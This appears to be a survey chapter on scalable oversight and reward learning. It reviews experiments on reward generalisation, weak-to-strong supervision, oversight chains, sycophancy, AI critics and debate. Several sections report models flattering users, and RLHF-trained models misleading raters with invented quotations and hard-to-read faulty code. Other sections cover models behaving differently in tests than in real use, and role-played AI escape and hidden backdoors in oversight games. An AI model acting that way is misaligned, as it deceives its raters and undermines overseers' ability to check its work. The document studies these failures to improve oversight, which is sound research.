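Their theory assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, so it treats an answer that nobody compared as average. It also assumes that the developer picks the pairs in advance, without knowing how good the answers are. The theory therefore doesn't cover comparisons gathered during training, like those that fixed the Pong policies. Slow growth is a reason to prefer such comparisons to a larger batch at the start.

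### Correcting the reward without new labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reuses existing comparisons because new ones cost money. After a period of training, the method weights each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the original model to produce those two answers. It then retrains the reward model with these weights and continues training the policy, with the KL penalty now measuring drift from the current policy instead of the original one.

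In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the policy's summaries won 62.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries after ordinary RLHF and 73.6% after two such corrections, with a reward model again as the rater. With GPT-4.1 nano as the rater, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. On a chatbot task, the gains were only three or four percentage points.

Much of the improvement may have little to do with reweighting. In a separate set of runs, ordinary RLHF scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the starting point of the KL penalty gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The researchers also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep them stable, so a pair of answers that had become a million times as likely would count at most 1.4% more. Each figure in this comparison comes from a single run, so the remaining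 third of the gain is uncertain. Still, the full method beat ordinary RLHF at every KL penalty strength they tried, which suggests that moving in stages is better than allowing more drift from the start.

### When the surroundings change

In the experiments described so far, the policy's answers changed but the kind of task stayed the same. A learned reward can also fail because the environment looks different from the one used in training. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained a reward model for a car-racing game on 500 comparisons from a real person. A planner then used the reward model and a learned simulator of the game to drive the car.

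The car could handle new tracks, driving a track in the opposite direction, and a wider road. It could also handle a change in the colour of the road or the grass, but its performance dropped significantly when the researchers changed both colours at once. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with the road, where the car should stay, and green with the grass, which it should avoid. When only one colour changed, the model could still rely on the other. The two colours had always appeared together in training, so the comparisons could not show that colour was irrelevant.

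This was an informal observation, reported without figures. The simulator had not trained on the new colours either, so it may have caused some of the failure. But it is a clear example of an unseen state that would give a person no trouble, since anyone watching could have pointed out the road.

The person also explained some of the choices by marking clips in which the car drove onto the grass as unsafe. The researchers treated preferences based on safety as certain and all others as only 75% certain. On a road that was barely wide enough, a car trained this way put staying on the road above everything else, and on very sharp turns it sometimes stopped. Reasons can therefore make a system more cautious in new situations, but only if they are accurate. The benefit disappeared when the researchers corrupted more than about 15% of the comparisons that involved an unsafe clip.

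*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) tries to extend a learned reward to new objects by inferring what the person wanted. If someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the learned reward may apply only to paintbrushes. In GIFT, a language model is used to infer the intent that distinguishes the person's demonstrations from behaviour the person did not prefer. That intent might be "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters modelling clay, the language model matches it to the paintbrush because both serve that intent, and the robot scores the clay with the old reward. GIFT treats objects irrelevant to the intent as distractions.

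A method that compared images would have chosen a dish scrubber, which looks like a paintbrush, and one that compared words would have chosen a toothbrush. On four simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, GIFT was better than other methods at predicting which of two actions the person would prefer. It beat the next-best method by about 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones. It also worked on a real robot arm.

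GIFT provides some evidence that a pretrained model can supply what the human data leave out. It learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons, but the researchers say it would work with either. Its weak point is the intention inferred by the language model, which may be too broad or too narrow, and GIFT has no way to abstain when it is unsure. The experiments also gave it written descriptions of the objects, so it didn't have to recognise them. For a superhuman system, the hard part would be deciding whether a new state serves the same purpose as an old one, and people might be unable to check that decision.

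### Good training results and bad behaviour elsewhere

Even a correct reward does not determine what a policy does outside its training tasks. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme example in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained a small language model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice correctly answered science questions labelled A and refused identical questions labelled B, while Bob did the reverse.

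The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. Answering as Alice earned more reward, so the model soon did so almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. The model could still answer the B questions, but training had selected behaviour that included refusing them. The same pattern appeared with larger models, and when the two sets differed in the kind of question instead of the label.

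Another version used years as the labels. Training on tasks from 2025 improved performance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed the failures on that year's tasks but left performance on 2027 tasks unchanged. New labels would therefore fix each failure only after it had appeared.

The researchers put the split behaviour into the model themselves, so the result shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they arise in ordinary training. They argue that the mechanism may matter in practice because advanced models can often tell tests from real use. If a model already behaved differently in tests, good test results could reinforce its behaviour there without improving its behaviour in real use.

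### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The experiments above used raters whose judgements were correct or easy to correct. *Weak-to-strong generalization* concerns a supervisor who makes mistakes that the system being trained could avoid. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a larger model on a small model's answers to questions. The larger model already had relevant abilities from pretraining, so it might learn what the task was and then do it better than its supervisor.

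The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, which the research group EleutherAI writes as

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the performance of another copy of the large model, trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copies all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, recovers none of it.

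A large student model can do better than its supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, for example, the student may learn the rule behind the correct labels more easily than it could memorise the exceptions. But if the supervisor always prefers longer answers, the student can easily learn that preference as a rule too. It can learn misconceptions shared by human raters in the same way.

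In their best-known experiment, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. They added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the weaker model's labels. This helps if GPT-4's confidence is justified, but it would also preserve its confident mistakes. With ordinary training, strong models still outperformed their weaker supervisors but fell far short of what they achieved when trained on correct labels.

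In the task closest to RLHF, the student learned to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers from a weaker model's predictions. It typically recovered only about 10% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling. For example, if the supervisor were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 75%, the student would reach 61.5%. Burns and colleagues concluded that methods like RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. These results are from 2023 and used models that are now old, so they are better evidence of the problem than of what current methods can achieve.

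Calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels to set the ceiling. Developers can use this measure to compare training methods on problems that people have already solved, but they could not calculate it for a system whose answers nobody can check. The measure is also an average, so a student that recovers 90% of the gap may still make the rare mistakes that a policy learns to exploit.

Supervising GPT-4 also differs from supervising a superhuman system because GPT-4 had trained on a lot of text in which people solved the same kinds of problem. The labels only had to bring out knowledge it probably already had. Nobody has written down solutions that are beyond human ability. A much stronger student might also be better at predicting its supervisor's mistakes, which would make them easier to copy.

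### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers could also train a model only on problems that its supervisor can label correctly and hope that it handles harder ones, which is called *easy-to-hard generalization*. Weak supervision and easy training data can work together. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the GPT-4 experiment, reports that the student was right even on some hard problems where the small model had failed.

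Leaving out the hard problems avoids training on wrong labels, but the training data then lacks hard-to-judge outcomes, so the learned reward has to extrapolate to them, as it did in the racing game. For example, a reward model trained on short proofs could learn to reward clarity instead of correctness unless some of the proofs were clear but wrong.

It is hard to know in advance which differences will matter. Iterated amplification at least produces labels for slightly harder questions, which can correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson from easy ones. A developer who relies only on easy problems has no such labels.

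### Chains of overseers

If a supervisor can oversee a slightly stronger model, that model might oversee an even stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would work. They wanted numbers like those in other safety standards, such as the American requirement that serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

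They used four games in which one side represents an overseer and the other tries to defeat it. The table gives their estimates for a target that is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. A gap of that size would give the stronger side a 91% chance of winning a direct contest.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
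| Mafia | Find the one hostile player through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault hidden in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others mostly because it has only two possible verdicts. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance. Players who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

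To make these estimates, Engels and colleagues had language models of varying ability play one another. From the results, they rated each model at overseeing and, separately, at defeating an overseer. They plotted both ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They then fitted straight lines to these points to predict the result of a contest between models at any two levels of general ability. To estimate a chain's chance of success, they multiplied the chances of success at each step and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance.

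More steps make each contest easier but add another chance to fail. Suppose overseeing is so much easier than evading that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and both skills grow at the same rate. The Elo formula then gives these results:

| Ability gap | One step | Best chain |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 58%, with 2 steps |
| 800 | 9% | 33%, with 4 steps |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 11%, with 8 steps |

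The chain greatly improves the odds of success across a 1,600-point gap but still fails almost nine times out of ten. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, one step across a 400-point gap would succeed 9% of the time, and four smaller steps would succeed less than 2% of the time. Chains are therefore useful only where overseeing is easier than evading, much as recursive reward modelling depends on it being easier to judge work than to produce it.

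Ability affects the odds differently in each game. In debate, better models were better judges but no more persuasive, which is promising for oversight. In the coding game, general ability improved attack far more than defence. However, stronger models attacked better mainly because more of their hidden faults worked, and their working faults were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. Their advantage might therefore level off once nearly all their attempts work, in which case the straight line would be too pessimistic for still stronger models.

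Other simplifications could make the estimates too optimistic. The researchers prompted models to deceive instead of training them to do it, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. They assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, although advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. Playing an escaping AI system in a story is very different from escaping. The estimates beyond the tested range depend on the lines staying straight, with neither side reaching a limit.

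A bigger gap in the evidence is that Engels and colleagues measured only single contests. They combined the results as if each step were independent, but a hidden flaw in one model could affect every model it later helps to oversee. The chain also requires each overseer to produce a stronger model that is trustworthy enough to take over its role, which is much harder than catching a fault in one program or choosing the right debater once. The first overseer in a real chain would be a person, but only language models played these games, so the results don't show how strong an overseer a person would be.

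## Experiments on people judging work beyond their ability

A rater who cannot tell which of two answers is correct has to choose on some other basis, such as which answer sounds more confident or agrees with what the user already believes. Researchers have studied what people reward in these cases, how far training exploits those preferences, and whether help from an AI system makes people better judges. The researchers can usually count the raters' mistakes because someone else has worked out the correct answers.

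### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because of it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using only these labels correctly predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

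The researchers also asked crowdworkers to choose directly between two replies to a user who held a misconception. One reply corrected the user and explained the mistake, and the other agreed persuasively. The researchers prepared a pair for each of 266 misconceptions. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers were not the users whose beliefs were at stake, so the argument itself, rather than flattery, must have persuaded them when they chose wrongly.

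Claude 2's reward model made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply above the correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues then used it to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic. About 75% of the replies it picked for these misconceptions still agreed with the user, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

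Agreeing with the user is only a fault when the user is wrong, and the 15,000 labelled pairs did not separate those cases from the rest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated them in three collections of human comparisons. They used a language model to grade both the user's claim and how far each answer endorsed it, and its grades matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of a test sample. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

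The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, people preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment they slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters are users choosing between answers to their own questions, whereas Community Alignment's annotators may approach the task with values more explicitly in mind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think such differences in procedure partly explain the results. If so, developers can reduce the reward for flattery by changing who judges the answers and how those judgments are collected.

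A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from sound judgements. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will often choose, with good reason, the response that agrees with the user, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. The racing car's reward model failed in the same way when it associated grey with the road.

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Models that had only been trained to imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Human preferences may still have contributed,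 since some of the example answers may have come from models that had already been through preference training. But the results are consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning did not remove that sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalized it.

### When approval rises and accuracy does not

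Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model of similar size wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it and write tests for it. For each task, the raters judged the model's answers to 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more for correct verdicts.

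For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one to general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Raters in a pilot study judged programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

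| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. In the first row, raters choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

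The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the earlier model's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on testing, and many faulty programs passed every test they wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier model's more readable program passed 58.3%. In its arguments about the stories, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and no longer contradicted itself halfway through. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The theory of raters who see only part of what happened predicts this pattern.

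It is less clear whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. The model being trained received so little of each story that it could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. In reruns, it learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, and could then raise its reward only by arguing better.

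Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general chatbot preferences, this time supplying the full stories and using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study, rerun the version with judgements of similar arguments, or retrain the programming model. The programming task had a milder form of the issue, because about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information to make the test realistic, though their paper does not mention this.

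The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers from these models. They are much weaker evidence of how often normal training produces such models. However, a reward model that never receives the story is much like a rater facing a hard-to-judge outcome, since neither can reward correctness directly. Training against such a judge can evidently make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Even that result may be fragile. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as its reward rose.

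### Non-experts between a model and an expert

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a more general way to test human oversight. It uses a task at which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts then score the result.

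In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and debunked claims. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only advice that the model gives consistently, with reasonable evidence. Doctors would then find out how often this worked. The non-experts would use the results to choose better methods until they had one they could trust without the doctors.

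Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified first version of the experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions at levels from high school to professional training. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story that would take 15 to 30 minutes to read. In each group, five people answered the same 100 questions. With help from the model, which often made mistakes, participants were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model alone and up to 36 points more accurate than they were unaided.

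These figures come from only four people per group. The researchers left one person in each group out of the results for doing too well unaided. That person scored 84% on the exam questions, compared with 57% for the rest of the group, and 89% on the stories, compared with 49%. The exclusions follow from the design, which needs people who lack something the model can supply, but the results therefore apply only to people weaker than the model. The sample is also too small to show how much such people vary.

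No expert would exist to score the final result for a superhuman system. Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods that succeed at the first attempt, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models, before anyone has to rely on them where the results can't be checked. A failed experiment is easier to interpret than a successful one. If a method doesn't help non-experts get sound advice from a model that doctors can still correct, it is unlikely to work on a system that nobody can correct.

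Success in these experiments depends on conditions that may not last. The chatbot had learned mostly from text that people wrote for other people, so its explanations often used ideas the participants could follow. No one had trained it to win the approval of judges like these when it was wrong. In the story task with three-minute judgements, the researchers had trained a model against a rough substitute for the judges, and people then did worse.

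### Models that criticise other models

A rater who cannot find a flaw in an answer may still be able to confirm it when an AI critic points it out. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that raters reported more flaws when they could read a model's critiques, and took only a little longer. They edited 15.3% of the critiques they used. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but raters also found a greater number of serious ones and gave the answers lower ratings. The critic had learned from people in the same pool of raters, so it mostly helped them be more careful at a task they could already do.

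OpenAI later built a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, describe each one, and check that an existing critic sometimes missed it. The contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with the usual RLHF procedure. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

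Experienced contractors also wrote critiques, usually taking about 50 minutes for each piece of code. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases when ChatGPT had made the error itself, and in over 80% when the bug had been inserted. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Most of those tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT had trained only on code.

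CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more false ones, and the researchers could choose the balance by adjusting the length. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

Critics have to keep up with the models they criticise to remain useful. CriticGPT began from the same pretrained model as the ChatGPT version it reviewed, so it had no advantage in size. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without specific training as a critic would need about 30 times as much pretraining to catch as many of the inserted bugs. Larger critics also caught more bugs.

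But a contractor had devised each inserted bug and could explain it. When the researchers used unaltered code, with no known bug, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and training on their choices produced a worse critic. People can't reliably reward a critic for finding a flaw if they can't confirm the flaw even after reading the critique. The same limit applies at each new level of recursive reward modelling.

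### When a person and an AI rater do better together

A person working with an AI system often does worse than the better of the two would alone, especially when the AI system is the stronger one, according to a 2024 review that Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) cite in *Human-AI Complementarity*. In their own study at Google DeepMind, they looked for a way to combine the two that avoids this problem. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. Careful human raters had already supplied the correct labels.

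The AI rater searched the web, selected quotations and reached a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence and took the most common verdict as its final one. Its confidence was the share of attempts that reached that verdict. In the first experiment, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences without help.

People were less accurate than the AI rater overall, but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. There, the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. Handing only those sentences to people therefore raised the total. The gain is

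share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy − AI rater's accuracy on those cases)

or 14.6% × 10.8 points, which is about 1.6 points.

| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging its 280 least certain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the evidence it had found | 91.3% |

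This works only if the AI rater is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and if people don't find the same sentences just as hard. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave one of the best results on these sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. However, every cut-off they tried within a fairly wide range did better than the AI rater alone.

### How help becomes over-reliance

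To choose the kind of help to give in the experiment in the table's last row, Jain and colleagues first compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 70 people for each. Some groups saw only search results or quotations, and others also saw the AI rater's reasoning, verdict or confidence. One group saw two opposing AI arguments and did no better than people without help.

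When the AI rater was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 84% to 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, the same information made people significantly less accurate than those without help. This *over-reliance* cancelled out the benefit, and it happened even though the screens warned that the information could be misleading. A verdict alone did no significant harm, but a verdict with reasons or a confidence figure did. Earlier studies suggest that people often accept an AI system's advice to save effort, and that making them decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance.

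Search results with selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were the only kind of help that improved accuracy overall. When the AI rater was right, this help raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI rater was wrong, they did at least as well as people without help, at 64.0% compared with 61.5%. The quotations were probably still useful in those cases, and people had to draw their own conclusions from them.

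In a later round, after many of the raters had gained practice, showing people evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard cases, and showing them the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Without help, a single person's accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and people without help now brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Practice may therefore explain part of the earlier improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the people who saw the evidence took part later than those who did not.

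Dividing the work by confidence also leaves the AI rater's confident mistakes uncorrected. Its accuracy figures imply that it got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and no person checked about 125 of those. In the best combination, these unchecked mistakes make up about three quarters of the remaining errors. Better help for the human raters cannot fix them, because the raters never see those sentences. A more capable system might make fewer such mistakes, but if it learned to sound certain to avoid checks, this method would not send people the cases they most needed to see.

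## Experiments on people judging debates

In Google DeepMind's study of Gemini's answers, people who read two opposing AI arguments judged no more accurately than people without help. Other experiments on debate have found gains ranging from zero to 28 percentage points. The size of the gain seems to depend largely on what the judges could find out for themselves and what the researchers compared debate with.

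In most of these experiments, researchers choose questions whose answers they know, so that they can check the judge's verdicts. One debater defends the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Both have something the judge lacks, often a story of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters read the story and quote from it. The judge sees only what they write, or gets too little time to read the story properly.

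### What to compare debate with

Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one expert, human or AI, argues for an answer without an opponent. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is correct only half the time. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would therefore score 50%, no matter how much the consultant knew.

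This can make debate look better than it is. Suppose people answer 60% of questions correctly by themselves, and an adviser who gives an honest opinion is right 90% of the time. Anyone who always agrees with the adviser scores 90%. If researchers make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, always agreeing scores only 50%, and people would do better to ignore the advice. A debate that led to 75% accuracy would beat this consultancy but be worse than asking the adviser for an honest opinion.

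The consultant is made to defend a wrong answer half the time because debate is meant for systems that might argue for whatever earns a reward. Comparing debate with a reliably honest adviser would ignore that problem. But few AI systems in ordinary use defend a wrong answer that often, so the standard consultancy score is a poor estimate of what people would achieve with a normal assistant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids forcing the consultant to argue for an answer it thinks is false. Recchia and colleagues use open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

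The standard comparison is uneven in another way, because the judge of a debate hears the case for both answers and the judge of a consultancy hears only one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal by testing *double consultancy*, in which two consultants argue for different answers and never respond to each other. On harder questions, the judge, a language model, was right 56.7% of the time after ordinary consultancy, 62.0% after double consultancy and 65.7% after debate. More than half of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore came from hearing both sides. On easier questions, double consultancy (82.2%) did about as well as debate (82.5%).

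### Reading the story, or only hearing about it

The earliest of these studies found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions and to pick supporting quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds with the story. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and worst when they had only the story. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

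Each argument had ignored the opposing one, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of replies. This time the researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them five minutes for each judgement. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% after they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after the replies. The differences were not statistically significant. Paying judges to abstain when unsure lowered the share of wrong answers to about 13%, with or without arguments.

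These judges could look up a disputed passage themselves, and the quotations told them where to look, so the arguments may have added little. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge completely. With people as debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent with the same story can quote it. Judging skill also varied. The better half of the judges scored at least 90% on human debates, and the top two made no mistakes in 36.

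Debate did not have the same advantage when AI models did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debate and 80% after AI consultancy. The models quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of the text they quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters. The models were also bad at arguing for wrong answers, so a lone AI consultant was less dangerous than a human one and could look safe for that reason alone.

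*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested how making AI debaters and consultants more persuasive affects the accuracy of judges. One method was to generate several arguments and keep the one that a judge was most likely to prefer. Language models acting as judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. For consultants, selecting persuasive arguments helped the wrong answer more. The researchers' explanation is that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

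People also judged these debates. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, they were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Letting them question the debaters made little difference. The gain from debate was the largest in any of these experiments, but the setting favours debate because a judge who has never seen the story has no other source of information, and a quotation from the story can settle the question.

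### Judges who already have an opinion

People already have opinions about many of the questions they might ask an AI system, unlike questions about an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and compared judges who held mainstream beliefs with sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) adapted that design and reports that debate also improved people's accuracy in the earlier study, although by less than in its own.

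Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects on which they expected people to have weaker opinions, such as nuclear fusion in the laboratory and supersonic aircraft. Across five experiments, they analysed answers from 507 people. Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone had built a working supersonic aircraft, and then a more specific one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then gave up. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, the participant answered the specific question again. In the consultancy experiment, the participant instead questioned a single copy that defended one of the two answers.

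| What participants did | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The researchers raised each p-value to account for the number of tests they ran. For the main result they used McNemar's test, which counts only the people who changed their answers. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 54 began with the wrong answer, and 19 of those switched to the right one. Only four of the 38 who began with the right answer switched away from it. If people had switched at random, the share switching would have been about the same among those who began wrong and those who began right, so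 the debates must have carried information. In the consultancy group, 16 of the 39 people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 18 of the 41 who began with the right answer switched away from it, about what one would expect if people followed whichever side the consultant had been told to take. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than in the debate group.

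The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it looks in the table. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. It finished nine points above, but with 80 to 92 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People who started with the wrong general belief, for example that no supersonic aircraft had ever worked, improved from 20.0% to 44.4% but were still wrong more often than right. Those who started with the correct general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

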